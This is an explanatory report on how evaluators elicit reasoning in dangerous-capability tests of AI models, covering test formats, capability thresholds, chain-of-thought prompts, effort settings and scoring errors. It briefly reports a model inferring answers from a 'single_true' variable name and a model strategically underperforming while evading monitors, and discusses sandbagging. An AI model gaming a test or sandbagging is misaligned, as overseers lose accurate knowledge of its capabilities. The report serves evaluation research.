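# Reasoning elicitation in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

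## What these tests measure and where reasoning comes in

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, or help a person do it. Developers run these tests on new models, usually as a fixed set (a battery), and government institutes and specialist firms run their own. The models are mostly large language models, which produce text one small piece, or token, at a time. A model's performance depends partly on how much it can write before answering, which evaluators influence through their instructions, the model's settings and the software around it. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform at or near its best on a test. Reasoning elicitation is the part of that work that gets the model to go through intermediate steps.

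### Domains and formats

Developers test much the same domains. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and machine-learning research, where the worry is that a capable enough model could leave society less able to manage AI risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on a model released that September, reports tests in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Autonomy, the capacity to act for a long time without human direction, is sometimes a separate domain. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, includes autonomy tasks such as a simplified version of a model copying itself from one computer to another. The institute grades its cyber tasks by the human experience they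 require, from under a year for an apprentice to ten years or more for an expert.

Within a domain, evaluators mix several formats. Multiple choice is the easiest to grade, since a program can do it, but the model may find the answer without using the skill being tested. This happened with a since-retired OpenAI biology test that was close to multiple choice. The model got five candidate proteins and had to identify which bind to a given target. Exactly one always did, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Some interim versions of Astra inferred it from a variable in the test environment whose name contained "single_true".

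In open questions, the model writes its own answer, which an expert grades or a program compares with real data. In one of OpenAI's newer biology tests, the model predicts a protein's function, and the score is R², roughly the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. Astra scored 0.40, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.30.

In agent tasks, the model uses a set of tools to work towards a goal over many steps. One OpenAI test contains 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78% on it. ExploitGym, a public cyber benchmark, has 869 challenges in which the model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack on an isolated target. Partial progress gets no credit, and a second AI model checks that the first did not take a shortcut.

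None of these formats includes a human user, though most misuse would involve one. An uplift trial does, testing whether people with access to the model outperform people with only a search engine, according to the unsigned primer *Dangerous-Capability Evals*. This is closer to what *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, wants dangerous-capability evaluations to measure. It describes a ladder on which every would-be attacker already has some rungs, and argues that what matters is which of the missing rungs the model supplies. A benchmark score is at best indirect evidence of which rungs those are.

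The formats also differ greatly in how much reasoning they allow. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter. In a much longer test, OpenAI had Astra look for unknown flaws in a widely used browser, using its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 subordinate agents. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so a one-hour test would have recorded a failure. Experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

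### From a score to a decision

Developers run these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to develop it further or deploy it. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards, and the evaluations are meant to detect when a model gets close to one. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold below each level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the level and draws up a response, which usually means tighter security for the model's weights and restrictions on how people can use it. If the assessment finds that the model has reached none of the levels, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment.

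Astra went through OpenAI's version of this process in about a month. In August 2026, OpenAI said preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, without waiting for a final determination. In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold and initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a group of testers.

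Findings can also differ within a single domain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, partly because it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. Findings can differ between closely related models too. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement while GPT-6.2 Sol does not.

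Turning a score into a decision takes a good deal of judgment. OpenAI set the threshold for the protein-function test at an R² of 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting such a threshold is difficult. Astra fell short with 0.40, and OpenAI thinks low performance on this task may indicate limited Critical capabilities. That inference holds only if 0.40 is close to the best Astra can do.

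### Why a low score needs good elicitation behind it

A high score is more informative than a low one. If a model completes a task without access to a leaked answer, it can do the task. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, run out of tokens, hit a broken tool or had to answer before it had worked anything out. Under-elicitation occurs when a model scores lower than it could have because of how the evaluator ran the test. On the retired protein-binding test, Astra scored 0.0%, while its weaker predecessor scored 7.6%. Astra may really be worse at this task, or it may have been under-elicited, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

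*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim which leaves out the elicitation used is only a claim about one test configuration. The audit builds on an observation by Apollo Research, an evaluation group, that models which fail a task with no tools, scaffolding or worked examples often succeed with a better setup. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

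Nobody in the field seems to dispute the principle. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the large developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists proper elicitation as one of the things that make a finding valid. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, includes the intention not to underestimate a model's full capabilities among the elements that developers' policies share. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation for cyber and for manipulation.

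Thorough testing is harder in practice. Some outside testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Researchers often share one rate-limited connection with other testers, so they reach usage caps before they can test thoroughly, and the larger benchmarks are becoming too expensive to run at all. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe the same shortages of access, information and time, and warn that they make evaluations less rigorous. These constraints all lower scores, which makes models look safer.

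Refusals also lower scores, so evaluators use a helpful-only model, which is a version of the model without refusal training. It doesn't always score higher than the ordinary version. On the protein-function test, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40, while on a test about which animal cells a virus can enter, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42. Running both versions and keeping the better result, as OpenAI did for protein function, seems sensible.

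### Whose best effort the test has to match

"The best the model can do" depends on who is trying to elicit it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a more exact definition, in which a capability evaluation produces an upper bound that the model will not exceed on some measure of risk in a given deployment. The evaluator chooses the measure (for instance, how many backdoors a coding model inserts into company software per month), builds a proxy task that resembles it, elicits the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolates to the original measure. If the elicitation is weak, the final figure is not an upper bound, because the model could perform better than the evaluator measured.

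Redwood then distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what a human adversary could get out of the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building software around it. A red team stands in for the adversary, and the argument works if the team is at least as capable as the people it represents. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is larger than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably more skilled. Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the risk that something in deployment inputs unlocks behaviour that never appeared in testing. Here the adversary is the model itself, which might, for example, be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming during evaluation).

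The two purposes share most of their techniques, but reasoning elicitation mainly helps with bounding what people could do with a model. Anyone who wants to misuse a model can ask it to work step by step, set its thinking to the maximum, pay for more tokens or download better agent software. An evaluator who does less than that has not bounded what such a person could achieve. Extra thinking helps much less against sandbagging, since a model that is deliberately underperforming can use it to fail more convincingly. Redwood addresses sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task itself, though even that works only under further assumptions.

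When Redwood wrote, it did not think models were capable of targeted sandbagging. That judgment is now out of date, since OpenAI reports that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could underperform strategically without the monitors catching it. Reasoning also matters for generalization in a more mundane way. If a test gives a model ten minutes and customers then give it tasks that run overnight, the model may show abilities in deployment that it had no time to show in the test.

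The effort needed to support the human-bounding claim depends on the adversary. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state with money and specialists. Google concedes that other actors may put far more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, and it treats this as a reason for conservative evaluations. It makes an exception for machine-learning research, where it does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does. The bound also goes out of date because prompting and agent software keep improving after release. Redwood proposes rerunning the evaluations as these improve, but this helps only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still react.

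### Four ways to add reasoning, and one question asked twice

An evaluator can add reasoning in four ways. First, they can prompt the model to work through the problem before it answers, writing out intermediate steps called a chain of thought. Second, they can use a reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of thought unprompted, and can also raise its reasoning effort, the provider's setting for how much it thinks per call. Third, they can use a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of repeated steps, so that it can reason over many calls and check its ideas against real results. Fourth, they can raise the token budget, which is the most tokens the model may use on one attempt, or let the model start again after a failure.

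All four use inference compute, the computation a model performs while working on a task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that a single benchmark score does not indicate how much inference compute the evaluator allowed. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI and the security firm Irregular conclude that recent models need large token budgets to show what they can do.

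A made-up question shows the mechanism on a small scale. A ferry leaves every 40 minutes, starting at 6:15, and takes 35 minutes to cross. On the far side, a bus leaves on the hour and half-hour and takes 50 minutes to reach town. If a passenger gets to the dock at 9:10, when does she reach town?

Suppose the evaluator turns the model's reasoning off and tells it to reply with only a time. The model has to find the next ferry, add the crossing, find the next bus and add the ride, all in the computation that produces its first few tokens. An easy mistake is to add both travel times to 9:10 and forget that she has to wait, which gives 10:35. Suppose the evaluator instead lets the model write out its working. The model lists the departures and finds that the next ferry leaves at 9:35. She gets across at 10:10, in time for the 10:30 bus, and reaches town at 11:20, which is correct. Each intermediate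 time it writes down becomes part of the input for the next step, so the model never has to do more than one small sum at once.

If a battery had a hundred such timetable problems and the developer set the threshold at 60 correct answers, the same model could fall below it in one setup and above it in the other. A current frontier model would probably get the ferry question right either way, and extra reasoning doesn't help on a test that is easy for the model. Astra got full marks on one cyber benchmark at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, though OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the security flaws during training. Scores in the two setups should differ on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, and a model approaching a threshold will face many of those.

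## Chain-of-thought prompts and when they raise scores

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to get a model to reason, since the evaluator needs no special access or extra software. A chain-of-thought prompt gets the model to write out its reasoning before answering. Researchers usually measure the effect against a direct prompt, which asks only for the answer (for instance, "Answer with just the letter"). How much chain-of-thought prompting raises the score depends heavily on the model and the type of question, and also on whether the grading program can find the answer in the longer text.

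### Prompt variants

The oldest variant uses worked examples. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Wei and colleagues, who in 2022 put problems with hand-written, step-by-step solutions before the real question. Models at the time tended to give a final answer immediately, and the examples got them to write out steps before answering. For the ferry question, an evaluator would first show a few other timetable problems with every departure and arrival written out. Researchers call a prompt with examples "few-shot" and a prompt without them "zero-shot". The examples seem to work partly by showing the model what form its answer should take. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes studies in which models still reached correct answers after seeing examples with invalid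 reasoning, as long as the prompt kept a coherent structure.

Also in 2022, Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step". This helps most with models that would otherwise answer first and explain afterwards. In an example from Pushkin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had to work out how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks. The model opened with 16 litres, reached the correct figure of 15 partway through its explanation, then added spurious steps and went back to 16. Telling the model to think first puts the working before the answer, so the working can still change it. Evaluators can also fit the wording to the test. For factual questions, the prompt in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tells the model to recall the relevant facts carefully, avoid a premature answer and finish with a line that starts "Final answer:".

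A third variant has the model plan, or break the task into parts, before solving it. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested this on open-ended questions. The model planned its response and then wrote it, and a second model graded only the response. Scores improved only slightly.

They also ran a more detailed experiment on maths and logic problems. The model first turned each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. In one condition it then answered straight from the plan, in another it worked through the plan step by step, and in a third an external program executed the plan. On many of the datasets, most of the gain over direct answering came from working through the steps rather than from having a plan, and the external program usually did this better than the model. In agent tests, the model often has a Python interpreter and can get much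 of the same benefit by using it.

### Why writing steps can help

A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. If a model with L layers has to answer immediately, it can perform at most L layer steps in sequence. If it writes T tokens of working first, each token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the sequence can be up to L × (T + 1) steps long. For a model with 60 layers and 200 tokens of working, that is up to about 12,000 steps instead of 60. The model only benefits if what it writes is useful, but the additional steps explain why written working can make a question easier to answer.

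On this account, writing out reasoning should help when each step needs the result of the one before, and help much less when the answer is a single stored fact. The evidence mostly fits, although recall can benefit too. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, suggest that a model trying to recall Australia's capital may do better if it first thinks about the country's major cities and about capitals built for the purpose. When they forced reasoning models to leave their thinking section empty, recall scores fell by an average of 6.9 points. GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 60.1% to 45.2% on a set of trivia questions. So a test of hazardous knowledge may need reasoning even if it mainly tests recall.

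### Letter probabilities and generated answers

A chain-of-thought prompt cannot help if the scoring method doesn't let the model write. Evaluators score multiple-choice tests in two main ways. In letter scoring, the evaluator gives the model the question and the options, then counts whichever answer letter the model rates most probable as the next token as its answer, so the model never writes anything. In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a reply and a program extracts the answer from it.

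WMDP, a widely used public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, uses letter scoring by default. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a set of 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. They built it to measure such knowledge and to test "unlearning" (removing the knowledge from a model). They give the model no examples and take whichever of the four letters has the highest logit (the raw score behind the probability) as its answer, using a standard open-source program to keep the prompts uniform. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) still scores WMDP by the most probable option.

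In a second version, Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the model does generate text. This version has 3,668 questions, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with those from the original set. Its prompt requires the entire response to consist of the word "ANSWER" and a letter, which gives an ordinary model no more room to reason than letter scoring does. A reasoning model can still think before it responds, so two models given the same prompt could do very different amounts of reasoning.

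The page lists no task parameters, so an evaluator who wants written reasoning has to change the task. Inspect, the underlying software from UK AISI, does support written reasoning. According to its *Solvers* documentation page, the multiple-choice component has a chain-of-thought option that is off by default. Another component rewrites any prompt to ask for reasoning, with the final answer on its own line at the end.

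How much this matters for WMDP probably varies by subject. Li and colleagues designed the benchmark to measure knowledge, and argue that a model with a low score likely lacks what it would need to help with misuse. That seems reasonable for recall questions, where having to answer immediately lowers a model's score relatively little. But some of the cyber questions are meant to test reasoning about source code and the interpretation of binary data, such as network packets, and having to answer those in a single token looks like a real handicap. Yi-34B, one of the models in the original paper, scored 76.3% on biology and 45.8% on cyber, with 25% expected from guessing. Its cyber knowledge may have been worse, or it may have needed to work out some of the answers, and letter scoring can't be used to separate these explanations.

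Researchers disagree about which method is better in general. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that letter scoring made sense for early models, which often couldn't follow an instruction to pick an option. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, it found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher when graded on their text answers than on their first-token probabilities. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the most probable first letter often doesn't predict what such models go on to write, especially on sensitive topics, where they may refuse.

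In a dangerous-capability evaluation, however, refusals are a reason to use letter scoring. If a model puts most of its probability on the correct letter and then writes a refusal, the evaluator has learned that the knowledge is probably there. Letter scoring can also give higher scores when the model doesn't refuse. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma, Google's open medical model, on questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 51.8% by letter probabilities and 47.6% when it generated an answer to a direct prompt. Since letter scoring takes very little compute, it seems sensible to run it alongside generated answers and not to treat either score as the model's limit.

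### How right answers become wrong ones

Longer answers are harder to grade automatically. If a token limit cuts off the model's answer to the ferry question just after it writes that the passenger gets across at 10:10, a program that takes the last clock time in the text will record 10:10. The program will then mark the answer wrong, even though the model was reasoning toward the correct time, 11:20.

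Pushkin and colleagues measured how much the extraction method alone can change a score. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose reference solutions end with four hash signs and a number. One extraction method searched the model's text for that pattern, and the other asked the model to state its final answer as a single number. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% by the first method and 86.9% by the second. With 16 examples, it had mostly picked up the format, and the two methods gave 81.1% and 84.5%. The rise under the first method came almost entirely from Qwen learning to type the hash signs, but it could be mistaken for a large improvement in maths. An explicit instruction about the format fixed most of the problem even with a single example.

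Truncation may also explain part of a result that Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute to the reasoning itself. They found that a step-by-step prompt lowered MedGemma's accuracy on the exam questions from 47.6% to 41.9%. They capped every reply at 256 tokens, and their program took the first valid answer it found. In one of the failures they print, the model discusses the options in order, starting with "A) Tuberculosis", which it considers unlikely. It hits the token limit on option B, before reaching the correct answer, D, and the program records A.

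The paper reports that the program failed to find an answer in 2.1% of step-by-step replies and 1.4% of direct ones, and argues that this gap is too small to explain the drop. But these rates cover only replies in which the program found no answer, so the tuberculosis reply would have counted as a successful extraction. The share of A answers also rose from 45.9% to 52.3% with the step-by-step prompt, although A was correct only 32.2% of the time. This rise would be expected if the program sometimes extracted the first option discussed, though the model clearly favoured A even with the direct prompt.

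Evaluators can avoid these errors. Sprague and colleagues adapted their extraction program to each model and dataset to keep the number of unreadable answers low, and they checked where in the output the answer appeared. Evaluators can also count truncated replies separately and read a sample of the failures. These checks are well worth the time in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because such grading errors usually lower the score.

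### Which tasks gain

The broadest evidence on where these prompts help comes from Sprague and colleagues. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct ones, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking the state of an object), 12.3 points on maths and 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought prompts and 56.1 without them.

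They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found much the same pattern. Scores rose by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but changed little or not at all on questions of common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. Of the 182 pairings of a model with a dataset outside maths and logic, 59 showed a statistically significant benefit, and 26 of those were on MMLU or its harder successor.

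Sprague and colleagues don't count the small gains outside maths and logic as a success for the technique, because a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer. They think a fair comparison would let the direct method use the same amount of computation in some other way. That objection is good if the aim is to find the most efficient prompt, but it matters much less to an evaluator trying to find out what a model can do, since an attacker can easily afford the extra tokens.

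The main limitation for dangerous-capability evaluations is the choice of tasks. Most of the datasets were multiple choice or short answer, and the experiments barely covered long tasks that require planning. Few of the questions resemble troubleshooting a laboratory procedure or finding a flaw in a large program. Any guess about such tasks has to rest on their structure. Tasks that involve tracing code, converting quantities or combining several conditions resemble the maths and logic problems more than the trivia.

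### What changes with newer models

Many models now write out their steps without being asked, so asking for them raises scores less. The table compares scores with and without a bare instruction to think step by step. In every row except the last, the model could still reason unprompted in the baseline. The last row, MedGemma, used a direct prompt as its baseline.

| Model | Test | Baseline | With the instruction | Source |
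|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 67.3% | 81.4% | Pushkin and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 88.6% | 90.9% | Pushkin and colleagues |
| Mathstral-7B | GSM8K | 83.8% | 86.1% | Pushkin and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | TriviaQA | 90.8% | 91.5% | Ma and Hewitt |
| GPT-5.2 | MATH | 90.4% | 91.6% | Ma and Hewitt |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH | 80.9% | 80.4% | Ma and Hewitt |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | MATH | 85.8% | 84.8% | Ma and Hewitt |
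| MedGemma-4B | Medical exams | 47.6% | 41.9% | Sadanandan and Behzadan |

Llama, a general-purpose model from 2024 with no particular training in reasoning, gained 14 points. Qwen and Mathstral, which had more of that training, gained about two. The effect was around one point in either direction for the reasoning models that Ma and Hewitt tested. Their four models improved by an average of 0.8 points on factual recall. Three got slightly worse at maths, though only Olmo's drop was statistically significant. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four, improved on both.

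*WearableQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about health data from wearable devices, compared a chain-of-thought prompt with an instruction to answer directly. With the chain-of-thought prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 gained up to 27 points on questions about a single signal, such as heart rate, and up to 14 on questions that combine several signals. Open-weight models gained only two or three points on average.

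These findings are compatible because the baselines differ. Ma and Hewitt added a sentence to a prompt that already allowed the model to reason, while *WearableQA* compared reasoning with a prompt that discouraged it. Telling a strong model to reason adds little because it already does so, but telling it not to can lower its score a lot. An evaluator with a modern model should therefore worry less about leaving out "think step by step" and more about leaving in an old instruction to reply with only a letter.

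### Tasks on which the prompt lowers scores

Worked examples can lower the scores of a model that already reasons well. Mathstral scored 83.8% on GSM8K when Pushkin and colleagues gave it only the problem, and at best 74.2% when they added human-written examples. They think the model loses accuracy because it has to imitate an unfamiliar style and format. Examples that Mathstral had written itself barely lowered its score, which supports this explanation. The evidence from Qwen is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper's text gives Qwen's best score with human-written examples as 83.4%, five points below the score without them, but the paper's results include a score of 87.6% with such examples, only one point below.

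Truncation probably doesn't explain all of the MedGemma result either. The step-by-step prompt corrected 512 of the model's 4,183 answers and made 750 others wrong. When asked directly for the longest cranial nerve, the model correctly chose the vagus nerve. With the step-by-step prompt, it noted that the vagus is the longest, but then considered the total length of all the branches and chose the trigeminal nerve. On simple recall questions, extra steps give a weak model more chances to bring in something irrelevant.

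These prompts have also mostly failed to raise scores on abstract pattern problems. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tested them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller open model. All three did worse with the prompt on a multiple-choice set of visual puzzles converted to text, and slightly worse on another set. On two more sets, GPT-3.5 improved, while the other two models stayed level or did slightly worse. Those models are far behind current ones, so the result is mainly a warning that a task can involve a lot of reasoning and still not benefit from a prompt that asks for it.

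### Where the prompt still matters

A chain-of-thought prompt matters most for models that don't reason unless asked, including many small open-weight models and any reasoning model run with its thinking turned off. Testing these models without one could easily understate their performance by ten points or more on questions that involve calculation, code or several dependent steps. On pure recall questions the prompt will usually change little, and it may lower a weak model's score, so the evaluator should also run a direct prompt.

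An instruction to think step by step is nearly optional for a reasoning model that can already reason before it answers. A one-point gain matters only if the score is very close to a threshold. Worked examples need more caution, and an evaluator reusing a few-shot prompt from an older test battery should first compare its scores with those from the question alone.

An evaluator who tries several prompts should choose between them on a separate set of questions, or report the score for each. Picking the better answer to each question would be misleading. MedGemma got 66% of the exam questions right with at least one of the two prompts, far above its score with either one. But each question had four options, so some of those answers were bound to be lucky guesses.

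## Reasoning trained into the model and its settings

Most leading models now reason without being told to, so evaluators control their reasoning mainly through the provider's settings. The most important setting is the effort level. Others limit how many tokens the model may write per call, turn reasoning on or off, and determine whether the model can see its earlier reasoning on later turns. These settings are easy to change but also easy to get wrong, and the highest setting doesn't always give the highest score.

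### How reasoning models differ from prompted ones

A chain-of-thought prompt relies on what the model has already learned about writing out steps. A reasoning model has had further training that rewards it for correct answers, often on problems whose answers a program can check. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* explains that such models usually write more tokens than conventional ones, so they use more inference compute even before anyone changes a setting. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that Claude uses those tokens to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon approaches that fail. On the ferry question, a reasoning model might start by adding both travel times to 9:10, notice that this ignores the timetable, and begin again.

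The reasoning is separate from the answer, which makes grading easier because the grading program only has to process the final answer. But evaluators using the companies' public services never see all of the reasoning, so it is harder for them to find out why a model failed. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods developers use to make the amount of reasoning adjustable. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the system prompt. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was trained with a penalty for attempts that exceed a token budget for the problem. With Qwen3, the software interrupts the reasoning when the token budget runs out. These methods mostly control the length of the reasoning, and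 Sun and colleagues point out that they don't guarantee a higher setting will do at least as well as a lower one on every question.

### Effort levels and their defaults

UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a documentation page for Inspect, lists seven effort levels: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Inspect converts each to the nearest setting the provider accepts, which isn't always equivalent. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still thinks about hard problems, but less than at higher levels, and it makes fewer tool calls. GPT-5.6 models treat the level as a ceiling, so even at high effort they may not reason at all about a question they judge easy.

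If the evaluator doesn't choose a reasoning level, the provider's default applies. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra default to medium. An evaluation that doesn't set the level would therefore test Opus 5.5 one level lower than Opus 5 and could understate how much the newer model had improved. A default run is a reasonable guide to what most customers get, but not to the most an attacker could get.

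Anthropic warns that a given effort level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking on Sonnet 5.5 as on Sonnet 5, and recommends trying the levels again on each new model. Max effort also isn't necessarily the most computation a customer can buy. OpenAI sells a separate "pro" mode on its recent models, which does more work per request at any effort level.

Settings also interact with prompts and scoring methods. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message suppresses thinking on that turn, so an old test prompt with similar wording could partly undo a high effort setting. Letter scoring, which needs the probabilities of the answer letters, may be unavailable. UK AISI notes that OpenAI's service rejects requests for token probabilities from GPT-5.5 and later models while they reason, and from Astra at every effort level. An outside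 evaluator therefore can't use letter scoring, the original WMDP method, on Astra.

### Budgets for one call and for a whole attempt

Older reasoning models accepted a thinking budget for each call. For Claude models from 3.7 to 4.5, Inspect converts low effort to 4,096 thinking tokens, high to 16,000, and the top two levels to 32,000. Anthropic and Google have since deprecated thinking budgets in favour of effort levels, and newer Claude models reject them.

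Each call's output still has a hard cap, which covers the hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer. A model can hit the cap before writing any of the answer. OpenAI suggests starting with at least 25,000 tokens in reserve, and Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 for several models at xhigh or max effort. If an evaluator raises the effort but keeps a 4,000-token cap from an older set of tests, the score may fall only because more answers get cut off.

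An agent test involves many model calls, so capping the tokens in each call does little to limit the total tokens used in an attempt. Fifty calls capped at 64,000 tokens each can produce up to 3.2 million tokens. Evaluators usually need a separate token budget for the whole attempt.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes one such control. In its example, Claude has 100,000 tokens to check a code repository for security problems. On its first call, Claude uses 5,000 tokens on thinking and a command. The command's output takes 2,800, and Claude's next round of thinking and commands takes 4,000. The second output and the final report use 7,200, leaving 81,000. The software resends the whole conversation on every call, but the budget counts each part only once.

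This budget is advisory and doesn't stop the run, but the model sees a running countdown of what is left. As the budget shrinks, Claude thinks less, so a tight budget could lower its score even if it finishes with tokens to spare. An evaluator who wants the model's best performance should probably leave the countdown off or set the budget very high.

### Passing earlier reasoning back

In a test with several turns, the model may or may not see its reasoning from earlier turns. Suppose it is looking for a bug and concludes in its hidden reasoning that the date-handling code can't be responsible. If the software drops that reasoning and the visible reply didn't mention the conclusion, the model may check the same code again on the next turn.

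By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models receive their reasoning from earlier turns, but its older models don't. Anthropic keeps all earlier reasoning for its recent models, but only the current turn's reasoning for Haiku 4.5 and some other older models. Inspect has its own option to replay all earlier reasoning, only the latest, or none. Replaying all of it uses up space in the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, but dropping it is a handicap that an attacker using the provider's defaults may not face.

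If an evaluator's software switches thinking on or off between a Claude tool call and its result, Anthropic disables thinking for that request without returning an error. Evaluators should therefore check the logs for reasoning tokens on each call, because the configuration file shows only the setting they requested. Newer Claude models can also reject a request if the software has edited earlier messages but kept the reasoning that followed them.

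### Does maximum effort give the maximum score?

Raising a model's reasoning effort can greatly improve its performance. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents using tools, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at different effort levels on 20 episodes of five tasks each. With higher effort, the share of episodes it completed rose from 55% to 100% in the basic version and from 10% to 90% in a harder one. An evaluator who used only the lower setting would have greatly underestimated the model.

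But the gains aren't reliable. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 agent runs. They compared no reasoning with high reasoning for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and low with high for OpenAI's o4-mini. Higher effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, which is a stronger claim, because "failed to improve" would include ties. The three models are now old, and the benchmarks didn't cover cybersecurity.

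Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence of harm in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They built tasks on which they expected extra reasoning to hurt performance. In one, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five irrelevant pieces of mathematics, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. There were 2,500 such questions, and another 2,500 that used Python snippets as the distraction.

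One of the study's two setups, the controlled one, varied reasoning with prompts such as "think harder" together with token budgets, or with the built-in effort levels for OpenAI's models. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly every fruit question correctly with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% with long reasoning. With the Python distractions, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The transcripts show models considering the simple answer and then returning to the irrelevant details.

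In the natural setup, Gema and colleagues did not specify how long the model should reason. They took five responses to each question and compared the shorter with the longer. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest. This is weaker evidence that length causes errors, since a response may run longer because the reasoning has already gone wrong. On a set of logic puzzles, o3-mini did better when the researchers requested more reasoning, but its longer responses in the natural setup were less accurate.

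These tasks are deliberately unusual. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning on the Python version in the controlled setup. Still, irrelevant detail is common in realistic tests. A cyber task may include thousands of lines of code unrelated to the flaw, and these probably distract models at least sometimes.

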